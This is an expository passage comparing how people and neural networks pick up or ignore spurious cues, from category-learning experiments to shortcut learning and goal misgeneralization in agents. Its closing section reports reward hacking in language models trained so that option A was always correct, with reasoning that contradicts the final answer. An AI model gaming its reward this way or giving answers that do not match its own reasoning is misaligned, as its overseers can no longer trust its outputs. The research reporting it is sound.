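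Such caution weakens the case for "red triangle" without removing it. With five equally common shapes and five equally common colours, there are 25 kinds of toy. At θ = 0.2, three red triangles favour "red triangle" over "triangle" by about 33 to 1, compared with 125 to 1 under strong sampling. At θ = 0.01, the odds are less than 2 to 1 after three red triangles but exceed 40 million to 1 after a hundred. Navarro and colleagues show that any θ above zero eventually leads to the same conclusion as strong sampling. Only a learner with θ = 0 could keep seeing red triangles without the examples ever favouring "red triangle" over "triangle".

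If people reason about sampling, telling them how the examples were chosen should change their answers. In a second experiment, Navarro and colleagues asked 20 people to imagine exploring a tropical country. Some read that a local guide had handed them delicious fruit, which implies strong sampling, and others that they had gathered the fruit themselves, more or less at random. The gradients narrowed by 3.0 points on average, and the story made no detectable difference to θ (p = 0.95). The guide group had only eight people, so a modest effect could have gone undetected, and Navarro and colleagues suspect that the hint was too subtle.

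People do seem to take sampling into account when the cues are more obvious. Xu and Tenenbaum varied how the examples in a word-learning study were actually chosen, and both adults and children generalized more narrowly when the examples appeared to come from the category itself. Gweon, Tenenbaum and Schulz (2012) reported in *Infants consider both the sample and the sampling process in inductive generalization* that even infants adjust their inferences when the cues to strong or weak sampling are explicit.

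People reason about animals' properties in a similar way. Someone who hears that grizzly bears have a certain enzyme may think that lions could have it too. Hearing that black bears also have it can make lions seem less likely to have it, since a speaker who keeps choosing bears may be describing something specific to bears. Ransom, Perfors and Navarro (2016), in *Leaping to conclusions*, attribute this kind of reversal to people's beliefs about how the evidence was selected. But Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, found that people followed the size principle more often when strong sampling was explicit, and even then not consistently. Peterson (2017), in *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains*, considers it far from settled whether the principle deserves the same law-like status as Shepard's law of generalization.

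So people are probably less inclined than an ideal strong-sampling learner to make a constant colour part of a rule, though few of these experiments tested that case directly. Most also gave people members of only one category. Weak sampling is the appropriate assumption when a task presents objects from several categories and gives feedback on each, as most experiments on learned attention do, because the objects aren't drawn from any one category.

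### Rules with exceptions

People also apply what they have learned to cases so unlike their examples that generalization based on similarity should be close to zero. In 1998 Michael Erickson and John Kruschke tested similarity against rules using rectangles that varied in height and in the position of a line inside them. One dimension, say height, sorted nearly all the training rectangles into two categories, tall and short. Two exceptions, one tall and one short, each had their own category.

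Erickson and Kruschke tested people on two new rectangles that were equally far from the boundary between tall and short. One was much closer to an exception than the other. If people judged by similarity to stored examples, they should have put the closer rectangle in the exception's category more often. They put it there 11% of the time, and the more distant one 10% of the time.

Erickson and Kruschke explained the result with a model, ATRIUM. One part learns a rule, which is a boundary on a single dimension, and another learns associations between stored examples and categories, much as ALCOVE does. A gate learns from prediction error which part to rely on for which stimuli. After training, the stored examples dominate only very close to a known exception, and the rule applies everywhere else, however far the new case is from the training examples. Kruschke reports that people slow down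 when they switch between objects that follow the rule and objects that are exceptions, which fits this division.

A model that uses only exemplars can explain the 10% and 11% if people attend almost entirely to height, because each example in memory is then equally similar to both test rectangles. But it accounted for only 89.9% of the variance in the full set of answers, compared with 97.7% for ATRIUM. In 2000, however, Robert Nosofsky and Mark Johansen pointed out that the displays had included numbers giving each rectangle's values, to make the task easier. If people remembered the numbers as part of the examples, the rectangles were less similar to one another than they were in the model.

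Nosofsky and Johansen repeated the experiment without the numbers. The 96 students who learned the categories well enough put the rectangle near the exception into the exception's category 34% of the time, compared with 4% for the other rectangle. The generalized context model now did almost as well as ATRIUM. It explained 97.3% of the variance with three adjustable parameters, while ATRIUM explained 98.5% with eight.

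Later experiments favoured rules again. Kruschke, who is defending his own model, reports repeatedly finding that people usually followed the rule even for new objects whose nearest trained neighbour was an exception. In 2007 Rodrigues and Murre offered a modified exemplar model that explained the earlier results better. In response, *Rule-based extrapolation* (2008) reported a new experiment that produced the same rule-like pattern, and Kruschke concludes that exemplar-only models can't account for it. Still, the 34% in Nosofsky and Johansen's version shows that an exception can influence a wider area than ATRIUM's account of the original experiment implied.

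Experiments in which people learn how one quantity depends on another support the case for rules. Kalish, Lewandowsky and Kruschke trained people on pairs of values that mostly lay on a straight line. A few pairs were off the line, including the one at the extreme end of the training range. When people predicted values beyond that end, they tended to return to the line instead of following the nearest example.

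People may use both methods, depending on the material. *Comparing Exemplar- and Rule-Based Theories of Categorization* reports that people rely on rules when stimuli are easy to confuse and on exemplars when stimuli are distinct. Tenenbaum argues that the two methods are ends of a continuum. As a Bayesian learner goes from many plausible hypotheses to one, its generalization changes from a smooth gradient that looks like similarity to a sharp boundary that looks like a rule.

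Nosofsky and Palmeri (1998) note that people have a strong impression of forming rules when they learn categories. With a colleague, they had earlier proposed *RULEX*, a model in which people adopt a simple rule about one dimension and memorize the exceptions. In the 1998 experiment, 227 students learned to sort nine objects that varied on four dimensions. Students could not sort all nine correctly by any single dimension, but they could sort seven correctly by either of two dimensions. They then classified seven new objects. There were 128 possible patterns of answers, but 27% of the students gave one of the two patterns that result from relying on only one of those two dimensions.

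Nosofsky and Johansen later showed that an exemplar model can also produce these patterns if different people put most of their attention on different dimensions. So we can't tell from the patterns whether a student used a rule or weighted the dimensions unevenly. Either way, students who relied on different dimensions disagreed about four of the seven new objects after learning from the same nine examples.

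## How well people really ignore spurious cues

People don't reliably settle on the right cue. When two students learn from the same examples and then disagree about a new object, at least one of them is wrong. Highlighting, in which people treat two equally good predictors unequally, looks irrational. There is stronger evidence for scepticism about human learning: people sometimes keep a misleading rule for an entire experiment, and they often discard cues that would have helped them.

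### Learning traps

In most of the experiments described so far, people found out the right answer on every trial, whatever they chose. In everyday life, they often see only the outcomes of the things they try. Someone who hears one dull talk and stops attending a lecture series never discovers that the other talks are good. A *learning trap* is a false belief that lasts because it keeps the learner away from the evidence that would correct it.

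Rich and Gureckis (2015) showed in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* that selective attention can trap people in a false belief even when outcomes involve no chance. They asked 101 people to play beekeepers. Each hive held one variety of cartoon bee, and the varieties differed in legs, body pattern, wings and antennae. A combination of two features, such as six legs and stripes, marked a bee as dangerous, and the other three-quarters of bees were friendly. Harvesting honey from friendly bees earned 2 cents, harvesting from dangerous ones cost 10 cents, and avoiding a hive had no effect. A player stung by a striped, six-legged bee might conclude that all six-legged bees are dangerous. The player would then also avoid spotted six-legged bees, which are friendly, and so wouldn't discover the mistake.

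Half the players saw an outcome only when they harvested, while the others always learned which kind of bee it was. In a test without feedback after 64 trials, the first group chose correctly 71.5% of the time and the second 81.5%. To check whether the first group was just more erratic, Rich and Gureckis measured how often each person's choices matched a rule based on only one of the relevant features. The average match was 83% in the first group and 74% in the second. Someone using the correct rule would match the one-feature rule 75% of the time, because the two rules agree on 12 of the 16 varieties. The first group had therefore moved towards the simpler rule. The groups' earnings didn't differ significantly, partly because a few people with full feedback harvested from nearly everything.

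Simulations with a version of ALCOVE help explain the trap. When the model learned only from the bees it approached, it kept avoiding some friendly ones. This bias disappeared when Rich and Gureckis either switched off attention learning or gave the model the same amount of feedback about randomly chosen bees. Without attention learning, though, the model took longer to learn which bees were dangerous. When the model got feedback on every trial, attention learning improved its performance. In these simulations, attention learning did harm only when the model's own choices determined what feedback it got.

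In *The limits of learning*, Rich and Gureckis (2018) found that people still fell into the trap when the experimenters introduced changes that should have prevented it. In *Can losses help attenuate learning traps?*, Li, Gureckis and Hayes (2021) repeated the experiment as part of a study of 215 adults. Fewer than a quarter of the participants whose feedback depended on their choices learned the full rule. After 128 training trials, 39% of the people in the original condition were using a one-feature rule.

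Caution does little to justify wrongly avoiding friendly bees. In this version, a friendly bee was worth 1 point and a dangerous one lost the player 3. A player who wrongly avoided bees with one combination of features met that combination 32 times during training. If one try was enough to learn whether those bees were friendly, trying was worthwhile for anyone who thought there was more than about a 9% chance that they were.

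Li and colleagues also reversed the payoffs, so that approaching most bees lost the player 1 point and approaching the rare friendly ones earned 3. The odds of learning the full rule instead of a one-feature rule were then about eight times as high. Li and colleagues suggest that frequent losses make people pay more attention. A simpler possibility is that players who act on a false one-feature rule now encounter the evidence against it. A player who believes that six legs mean a friendly bee will approach every six-legged bee, and half of them will sting, so this belief can't form the same kind of trap.

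### The cost of narrow attention

Narrow attention can also make people miss changes in the task. Liu (2025) notes that people caught in a learning trap often don't notice when the rewards later change. But people can miss a change even with full feedback, because they have stopped looking at the cue that now matters.

*The Role of Category Structure in Category Learning* (Yim and Sloutsky, 2013) describes a 2010 study in which Aaron Hoffman and Bob Rehder compared two ways of learning the same kind of category. Some people learned by classifying, which is like deciding from a dog's eye colour whether it is a husky or a malamute. Others knew the category and had to infer a missing feature, like the colour of a malamute's eyes. Eye tracking showed that the classifiers narrowed their attention, and they then had trouble learning a new category. The people who had inferred features did not have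 this trouble.

The comparison group matters because anyone needs time to learn a new category. Yim and Sloutsky's own experiment had no such group. They showed 33 adults artificial flowers with six coloured shapes around the centre, only one of which was the same in every member of the category. Halfway through, without warning, they switched to a category in which the constant shape was in a different position. Accuracy fell sharply just after the switch, but over the whole second half people were right 87% of the time, not significantly worse than the 92% in the first half. Some of the drop may reflect only the need to learn a new category.

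Adults also discard cues that are useful but imperfect. In *The Role of Attention in Category Representation*, Gao, Turner and Sloutsky (2024) taught adults categories in which one feature always predicted the category and several others usually did. After training that emphasized the perfect feature, people classified by that feature alone and remembered it better than the rest. When the training emphasized all the features, people remembered all of them well. Adults can evidently remember the less reliable features, but they tend not to if one cue is enough.

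### What young children notice

If narrow attention is costly, young children should sometimes do better than adults, because they spread their attention more widely. *Costs of Selective Attention* describes two experiments with 34 children aged four and five and 35 adults. In the first, the adults were better at detecting changes in shapes they had been cued to attend to, but the children were better at detecting changes in the other shapes. In the second, both groups searched a display, and the children later remembered more than the adults about features that had been irrelevant to the search.

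Nathaniel Blanco, Brandon Turner and Vladimir Sloutsky tested how children and adults respond when the feature that matters changes. Ohio State University's *Young kids avoid one learning trap that often snares adults* (2022) describes how 30 children aged four and five and 38 adults learned to tell two kinds of imaginary creature apart. One feature always distinguished them, others usually did, and one was identical in both. Adults quickly found the decisive feature and looked at almost nothing else. Children learned more slowly and kept looking at everything. Then the feature that had been identical became the decisive one. Children noticed the change sooner, while adults fell back on the features that were only usually right.

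Children can have this advantage even when they follow a rule well. Gao and colleagues describe earlier work by Deng and Sloutsky, in which four- and five-year-olds remembered all the features of a creature about equally well, even when they had classified it by a single feature that perfectly predicted its category. Adults mainly remembered the feature they had used. So a learner can base decisions on one cue and still remember the others.

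Stein (2026), in *The Development of Selective Attention in Children's Emotion Reasoning*, cites modelling work suggesting that adults often use fewer cues even when this makes them somewhat less accurate.

Liquin and Gopnik (2021), in *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults*, turned the bee task into a game for children. Players decided whether to put each of 16 blocks on a machine. Blocks called "zaffs" earned a star or sticker, and any other block lost the player two. Every block was a zaff unless it had one particular combination of colour and pattern, such as white stripes. In the first study, 10% of 42 adults identified the zaffs correctly afterwards, while 69% followed a rule about colour alone or pattern alone.

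A later study compared 45 adults with 64 children aged four to seven. The children, especially the youngest, were more likely to learn the full rule. Early on, children and adults made similar guesses about whether an untested block was a zaff, but four- and five-year-olds tried a block they expected to be costly about 76% of the time, compared with about 6% for adults. When a further study gave children the kind of evidence adults usually collect, and adults the kind children collect, each group learned like the other.

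Exploring lowered the children's rewards. The youngest finished with 8.75 stickers on average, while the adults finished with 11.16 stars. In such a short game, the adults' caution is easier to defend than it was with the bees, because trying a doubtful type of block was worthwhile only if the chance that it was a zaff was above one in three. The children also weren't significantly better than adults at judging blocks with a new background colour, so they may have learned more about particular blocks than about a general rule.

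Researchers disagree about why children behave this way. Liquin and Gopnik's results suggest that children are more willing to accept losses to get information. In Ohio State University's *Kids' brains are built for distraction*, Sloutsky attributes children's exploration to immature working memory, which makes it hard for them to keep a plan in mind and filter out distractions. If Sloutsky is right, children's broad attention is partly a limitation that happens to help when the important cue is unexpected.

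### Cues that matter only in some places

A cue can be relevant to some objects and irrelevant to others. Obsidian and anthracite are both shiny black rocks, and a geologist tells them apart by their surface texture. Breccia and conglomerate both contain large fragments, and the geologist tells them apart by checking whether the fragments are sharp or rounded. Psychologists call this *region-specific attention*, because the learner has to weight dimensions differently in different regions of the space of possible objects. ALCOVE and the standard generalized context model can't do this, since they use one set of weights for all objects.

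In 2009, Mark Blair and other researchers used eye tracking to test whether people ignore irrelevant features. In one of their tasks, the first feature of an object determined whether the second or the third feature mattered. People who mastered the task looked least at whichever feature was irrelevant to the object in front of them. But 9 of 27 participants in the first experiment and 16 of 38 in the second failed to reach the required accuracy.

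Robert Nosofsky and Mingjia Hu found in 2023 that people do better when each category lies within a single region. They showed 180 undergraduates rectangles that differed in colour, height and the position of a line inside them. The line's position determined the category of red rectangles, and height determined the category of blue ones. In one condition there were four categories: red with the line on the left, red with the line on the right, short blue and tall blue. In another, the researchers merged these into two categories, one of which contained both red rectangles with the line on the left and short blue ones.

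The key test items closely resembled a training example from one category but had the relevant feature of another. Among the better-performing half of each group, people given four categories followed the relevant feature 71% of the time, compared with 34% for people given two. A person with four categories needs only one set of attention weights for each category, but a person with two must switch weights within a category. Even with four categories, the task was harder than when the same dimensions mattered for both red and blue rectangles, where the better half followed them 94% of the time. Having four categories didn't help the weaker half, so the finding applies to people who were already learning reasonably well.

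A cue is often spurious only in some settings. Learning to ignore such a cue everywhere is fairly easy, but many adults don't learn within an experiment to ignore it only where it misleads.

### Blindness to useful features

In the most direct comparison with machines, Gaurav Malhotra, Marin Dujmović and Jeffrey Bowers taught people and convolutional networks to sort unfamiliar objects that differed in shape and other features (*Feature Blindness*, 2022). People concentrated on shape and overlooked many of the other features, even when those predicted the category better. They learned to use only one feature when several were predictive, and often failed to learn the categories when shape didn't help. The networks relied more on the other features than on shape, and increasingly so as those features became more predictive, even after earlier training had given the networks a bias toward shape.

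Malhotra and colleagues also found that people used the more predictive features less than a statistical model with no initial preferences did. The examples contained enough evidence to favor these features, but people's preference for shape outweighed that evidence or kept them from noticing the features.

Whether it is an error to ignore a feature that was predictive in training depends on what happens afterwards. Suppose that shape gives the right category 80% of the time, both in training and later, while a small mark is right every time in training. If the mark stops working later, someone who relies on it will be guessing between two categories and will be right half the time. Relying on shape is therefore better if the chance that the mark will keep working is below 60%. Above that, ignoring the mark lowers expected accuracy. A person who ignores the mark behaves the same way in both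 cases, so we can call that behavior robust only if we assume that the mark was spurious.

This defence doesn't apply to the bee task. Both relevant features remained valid cues throughout, so a player who ignored one of them did worse and gained only a simpler rule.

### What the laboratory leaves out

A defender of human learning can reply that these tasks remove the knowledge people normally rely on. Nobody knows in advance whether a cartoon bee's legs or its stripes should matter. But someone who falls ill after eating raw chicken doesn't usually give up raw carrots or roast chicken, even though the danger, as in the bee task, comes only from two features in combination.

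There is little evidence that knowledge protects people from spurious cues. People finished a video game faster when its objects looked familiar, but that doesn't show that they ignored spurious cues. The robot-building task in *Overcoming distortion in multidimensional predictive representation* is a closer test because it mixed real links with coincidental ones, but matching categories helped people only during training. One of the paper's reviewers pointed out that about a quarter of the participants seemed to learn whole configurations rather than separate features. Another noted the existing literature on illusory correlations and superstitious behaviour.

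Prior knowledge can also cause the failure. The people who overlooked predictive features in Malhotra and colleagues' experiments did so because they already preferred shape. Laboratory tasks are also easier than ordinary life in some ways, because they present a few clearly visible features and give prompt, accurate feedback on whatever a person tries. A better test of the reply would repeat the bee experiment with materials like the chicken and the carrots, but the same payoffs and feedback, and count how many people still avoided the harmless combinations.

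## Which cue neural networks pick

Neural networks also favour some cues over others when several fit the training examples. In *shortcut learning*, a network comes to rely on a spurious cue because it is easier to learn than the relevant one. A cue's reliability in training affects whether a network uses it, but networks sometimes rely on the less reliable of two cues. The choice also depends on how easily the network can extract each cue from its input and which cue it learns first. Learning one cue can remove the error the network would need to learn the other.

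### Cues that are easy to extract

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a cue's *predictivity*, how often it indicates the right answer in training, from its *availability*, how easily a network can extract it. Availability roughly corresponds to salience in people. To vary predictivity and availability separately, the researchers built artificial examples from two hidden numbers, one for each cue. They multiplied each number by its own factor, then mixed the results into a list of 100 values. A larger factor makes a cue more available without changing its predictivity.

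When both cues were right 90% of the time, networks relied more on the one with the larger factor. If the factor was large enough, they could favour that cue even when it was less reliable. Linear networks stayed fairly close to the statistically best mix of the two cues. A single layer of nonlinear units was enough to create a bias, and deeper networks were more biased.

Size has the same effect in pictures. Hermann and colleagues trained an image network on pictures that each contained a circle and a square. The colour of each shape indicated the category. The network relied too heavily on the larger shape's colour, even when that colour was the less reliable cue. This may help explain why the classifier labelled animals as wolves when the picture contained snow, since the background usually fills more of a picture than the animal does.

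An easy cue can have an advantage before training starts. In an experiment from *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), an easy cue predicted the correct label 65% of the time and a hard cue 90%. A simple decoder could read the easy cue from the untrained network's activity about 75% of the time (guessing would give 50%), but it could not read the hard one. The network learned the easy cue first and later came to rely more on the hard one, but it still followed the hard one less than 80% of the time.

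### How one cue starves another

If two cues always occur together, the one that a network learns faster can keep it from learning the other. Suppose a simple network multiplies each cue's value by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability with the logistic function. For one category the first cue has a value of 4 and the second a value of 1, and for the other category the values are −4 and −1. Both weights start at zero. For an example of the first category, gradient descent makes this change:

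change in weight = rate × error × cue value

The first weight grows four times as fast as the second and also multiplies a value four times as large, so the first cue ends up with 16 times as much influence. When the two cues together make the network 99% sure of the right answer, the first cue alone would make it 98.7% sure and the second only 57% sure. By then the error, which is 1 minus the probability the network assigns to the right answer, has fallen from 0.5 to 0.01, so the network learns very little more about the second cue from further examples. If both cues had a value of 1, the second alone would make it 91% sure.

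This is called *gradient starvation*. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) formally defines one feature as starving another if strengthening the first weakens the trained network's response to the second. The paper proves that this happens in very wide networks that behave almost linearly in their weights, when the same examples contain two features of different strength. It also trains a small nonlinear network on two classes of points that a curved boundary separates well. Moving the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate them, made the network use only their horizontal position and ignore their height. The resulting line ran very close to the points, but longer training and several standard adjustments did not bring back the curve.

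*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term with a more familiar example. The researchers altered photographs so that light intensity distinguished cats from dogs. A network trained on these photographs classified new ones perfectly if they had the same alteration, but failed on ordinary ones. The training photographs still showed whiskers and outlines, but the network had not learned to use them.

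Gradient starvation resembles blocking, except that nobody has to present one cue first. A network can learn one cue before the other even when every example contains both. This isn't always harmful. If the easy cue keeps working, ignoring weaker ones can stop the network from learning accidental details of its training data.

Starvation is this severe only when the cues occur together nearly all the time. The linear networks in Hermann and colleagues' experiments saw many examples in which the two cues disagreed, and each of these examples produced an error the network could learn from.

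### A simple cue against an XOR rule

In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) proved that a nonlinear network trained by ordinary gradient descent can fail in this way. Each example is a list of d values, each 1 or −1. The correct category depends on whether the first two values differ, a rule called exclusive or (*XOR*). The Type II categories in Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins's experiment have the same structure. The third value is a spurious cue that matches the correct category in all but a fraction λ of the examples, and the other values are noise. The network has two layers, and both learn.

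Early in training, the network's weights for the spurious cue and for the XOR rule both grow by a roughly constant percentage at each step. But the spurious cue's weights also get an extra push from the start, about √d times as large as the XOR rule's. This is because the third value predicts the category by itself, while the first two predict it only together, so a unit gets little benefit from either until it has begun to combine both.

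Once the spurious cue dominates, its weight changes roughly as follows:

change in weight ≈ rate × weight × (1 − λ − p)

Here p is the probability that the network assigns to the category the spurious cue indicates. Growth stops when p reaches 1 − λ, where the network's confidence in the cue matches the cue's reliability. The error on most examples is then small, and the XOR rule's growth slows exponentially as the network's confidence rises.

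The theorem covers the case where exceptions are extremely rare, with λ shrinking faster than 1/log d as the examples get longer. LaBonte and Muthukumar trained the network for about as many steps as it would need to learn XOR without the spurious cue. As d grows, its accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the cue is right and 0% on examples where it is wrong.

If exceptions are more common, the network may eventually learn the rule. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's formula for an idealized single unit, a weight for the XOR rule that starts at 0.01 catches up with the spurious weight after about 13 units of training time when 10% of examples are exceptions, 59 when 1% are, and 404 when 0.1% are. The relative times are more reliable than the absolute ones, because the rule stayed suppressed in one simulated run with 10% exceptions. These figures fit the finding that a few levels with a randomly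 placed coin made CoinRun agents much more reliable.

Even in simulations where the network learned XOR, it retained the spurious cue, with some units responding to the rule and others to the cue. Deeper image networks seem to separate the two less clearly. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2025) used tasks such as classifying photographs with a digit in one corner that nearly always matched the category. No single part of the network was responsible for the shortcut. The early layers did most to encode the spurious cue, while the later ones did most to lose information about the relevant cue.

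### Texture, shape and size

In 2018, Robert Geirhos and other researchers reported that convolutional networks rely more on texture than on shape, while people rely more on shape. They had both classify images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as an aeroplane with a texture taken from clocks.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that this test exaggerated the difference. The texture covered the background as well as the object, so the networks received more of it. The texture also contained colours and pieces of outline from the original object. People answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have directed them towards shape.

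Other work supports these doubts. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026), people often disagreed about which texture the original test pictures showed. Their agreement score was 0.29 for texture and 0.73 for shape, where 1 is perfect. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the texture from the background raised networks' scores for relying on shape, although the networks had not changed.

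Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time from images and measured how much accuracy remained. An older kind of network with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture. It kept 83% when they cut the image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces, which disrupts the overall shape, but only 28% with a 6 × 6 grid, which also disrupts local shapes. With the 6 × 6 grid, the 20 people tested kept 76%, the older network kept 62% when trained with modern methods, and a newer network kept 65%.

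The comparison between texture and shape is somewhat uneven because, by Burgert and colleagues' measures, the smoothing left about half of the texture, while the finer shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape. The comparison between people and networks doesn't have this problem, because both saw the same pictures. Older networks depended more than people on small details, whether these are called texture or local shape, and better training closed much of the gap. The task also matters, since networks trained on medical images relied more on colour and those trained on satellite images relied more on texture.

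In *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning*, Qiu and Leong (2026) compared networks with children on a task where only one feature was relevant. They showed six pairs of unfamiliar objects to 24 children aged five to seven and named the objects in one, three or all six pairs. The children then picked out the members of the category from 12 new objects. A convolutional network learned from the same kinds of pairs. The table gives the share of correct answers when only one pair was named and the objects were easy to compare.

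| Relevant feature | Children | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Pattern | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| Size | 0.69 | 0.91 |

Size was the hardest feature for the children and the easiest for the network. The network's success with size fits the idea that a cue's availability depends on its number of pixels. With names for all six pairs, the network reached 0.80 on shape, but only if the objects were easy to compare.

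The overall scores are less comparable. Only about eight children contributed to each figure, and their score counted how many of the six category members they chose, so wrongly choosing other objects didn't lower it. The network's score counted both missed members and wrong choices. The children also had years of experience with objects, and Qiu and Leong leave testing networks pretrained on other images to later work.

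### Rules and exemplars in networks

A network can also differ from people in how it combines cues. *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2021) adapted the older psychological tests of rules and exemplars to measure this separately from a preference for one feature. Suppose green objects are "daxes", purple ones are "feps", and shape is irrelevant. In every version of the test, the learner has to classify a green circle, a combination it has never seen.

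In the *cue conflict* version, training includes only green diamonds and purple circles. Colour and shape are confounded, so the learner's label for a green circle shows which feature it favours. In the *zero-shot* version, training includes green and purple diamonds but no circles. The *partial exposure* version adds purple circles to these. A learner that has found the colour rule still calls the green circle a dax. A learner that compares whole examples now has evidence for both labels, because the green circle shares its colour with a dax and its shape with a fep.

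Dasgupta and colleagues turn the results into two scores:

feature bias = accuracy in cue conflict − 0.5

exemplar bias = accuracy in zero-shot − accuracy in partial exposure

An exemplar bias of 0 means that the learner follows a rule. Standard networks of the time favoured particular features and were exemplar-based, while people, according to Dasgupta and colleagues, typically follow the rule. The contrast is probably less sharp, since similar examples also influenced people in some of Nosofsky's experiments. Still, it points to a second way a spurious cue can do harm, which is that a network may learn the relevant cue but keep using the spurious one too, even after seeing examples that should have ruled it out.

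### Colours and corners in mazes

The same questions arise about goals. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find a yellow line, but the agents usually chose a yellow gem over a red line. To find out why, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simpler maze. They noticed that shrinking the original pictures to the size the agent saw made the lines disappear about half the time and the gems about a fifth of the time, so they redrew both objects to remove this difference.

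The first 100 agents differed only in their random seed, the number that sets a network's starting weights and, here, its training mazes. Most still chose the yellow gem over the red line. But when the line was green, many chose it, while others kept choosing the gem.

This happens because computers store each pixel's colour as separate values for red, green and blue, and yellow is a combination of red and green. An agent can therefore find a yellow line using only the red values or only the green ones. Against a black background, an agent that uses only the green values can't detect a red line, so it goes to the yellow gem. Its apparent preference for colour over shape therefore depends on which of two equally good channels it happened to use.

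Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested this idea by having agents choose between a red line and a green line on a black background. The agents split roughly evenly between the two, though many had no strong preference. Their choices accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly they preferred the yellow gem to the red line. Some of the rest may reflect real learning about shape. For example, one agent preferred the green line to the red line, but the red line to the yellow gem.

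Rare outcomes also appeared by chance. Of 512 agents trained to find a white line, only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A developer who examines one trained network may therefore learn little about what the same training procedure would produce next time.

The agent in another maze experiment didn't settle on one goal. Langosco and colleagues had trained it to find cheese that was always somewhere in a 5 × 5 area in the top-right corner. For *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues put the cheese elsewhere in about 5,000 mazes and looked at the point where the route to the cheese split from the route to the corner. The agent went to the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes. In the rest, it went to the corner or reached neither.

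A statistical model using only three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the decision point, predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese. Straight-line distance mattered even after Mini and colleagues controlled for the number of steps, so the cheese seems to have attracted the agent more strongly when it was nearby.

Mini and colleagues also found 11 groups of units in the network whose activity tracked the position of the cheese. When they replaced this activity with activity from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else, the agent's most likely next move changed in 40% of mazes, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. Raising a single unit's activity often sent the agent to a part of the maze with no cheese.

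So the agent had learned about both the cheese and the corner, and its surroundings determined which had more influence. Heading for the corner would not have been enough in training, because the agent still had to find the cheese once it got there. The agent had acquired two tendencies that worked well together in training and conflicted only when the cheese moved, so it is too simple to describe it as choosing one of several rules that fit the examples.

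### Games that become easier

An agent that relies on a spurious cue may fail when the cue disappears, even if the task gets easier. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) introduced *HackAtari*, a collection of more than 224 variations on old Atari video games. Most make the game simpler or change only its appearance. For example, the player in Freeway has to get a chicken across a busy road, and in one variation all the cars stand still.

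In Pong, the computer opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so an agent can work out the ball's height from that paddle's position. Earlier research had found that agents learn to do this. In HackAtari's version, the opponent stays still while the ball travels towards the agent. The ball behaves as before, but agents that rely on the opponent do much worse. Maps of which parts of the screen influence an agent had not revealed the problem, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles.

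Blüml and colleagues tested about 130 people on one variation of each of 15 games. People's scores rose in 13 of them, fell slightly in one and clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze had changed. AI agents mostly did much worse on the variations. Those trained with the most robust method, IMPALA, lost more than half their score in 10 of the 15 games. Agents that received a list of objects and their positions coped well with changes of colour, but most changes to the gameplay still caused large drops in score.

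Several features of the comparison favoured people. Blüml and colleagues chose variations on which most agents did badly and people could be expected to do well. People could also keep learning during their 15 minutes on the new version, while the agents could not learn during the test. People had practised the original for less than half an hour, while the agents had trained on 200 million frames, or more than 900 hours of play. Someone who had played only one version of Pong for that long might also have come to depend on the opponent. But these differences don't explain why an agent would fail to cross an empty road. It had evidently not learned anything as general as "go to the other side".

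### Language models

Most of the networks described so far learned their tasks from scratch. Language models learn a great deal from text before anyone trains them on a particular task, so they may start with a better rule than the spurious one. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, tested whether this keeps them from learning the spurious rule. They used reinforcement learning to train models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families on 1,266 multiple-choice maths problems. In one version, the correct answer was always option A. Every reward was accurate, but a model could earn it either by solving the problem or by choosing A.

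The test shuffled the answer positions. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion adjustable weights, got 26% right and chose A 99% of the time. After training with shuffled positions, the same model got about 67% right. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 82% to 31%. The larger Qwen models, with 7 and 14 billion weights, mostly kept solving the problems.

Gradient starvation may explain why some models resisted. A model that already solves nearly every problem earns almost the full reward without using position, so training does little to push it towards the position rule. In this case, starvation protects the intended rule. But the result for Llama 3.1 8B shows that ability alone isn't always enough. The training design may have contributed, because in the first stage the models had to answer with a single letter and no reasoning. This made the problems harder to solve than they would be later, while position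 was an easy cue.

Some models could still solve the problems. In one example, Qwen2.5-3B correctly worked out that one drink cost $2 more than another, which was option D, and then answered A. In 66% of Qwen2.5-3B's test responses, the reasoning supported the correct answer but the final choice was wrong, as judged by another language model. A stricter check, which looked only for the correct number, put the figure at 19%. By either measure, accuracy alone would have understated what the model could do.

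The position rule also spread to other questions. On 50 questions about subjects such as biology and logic, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 72% to 80% of the time, compared with 24% to 32% after training with mixed positions. When Mishra and colleagues asked it to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work, it chose killing in 84% of 50 attempts if that was option A, and never if it was option B. The model had learned to favor option A, but anyone who tested only the first arrangement could easily have concluded that it preferred violence.

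Another 200 training steps with mixed positions helped some models more than others. Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose killing 70% of the time when that was option A. These models are small by current standards, and the strongest models might respond differently to the same training.

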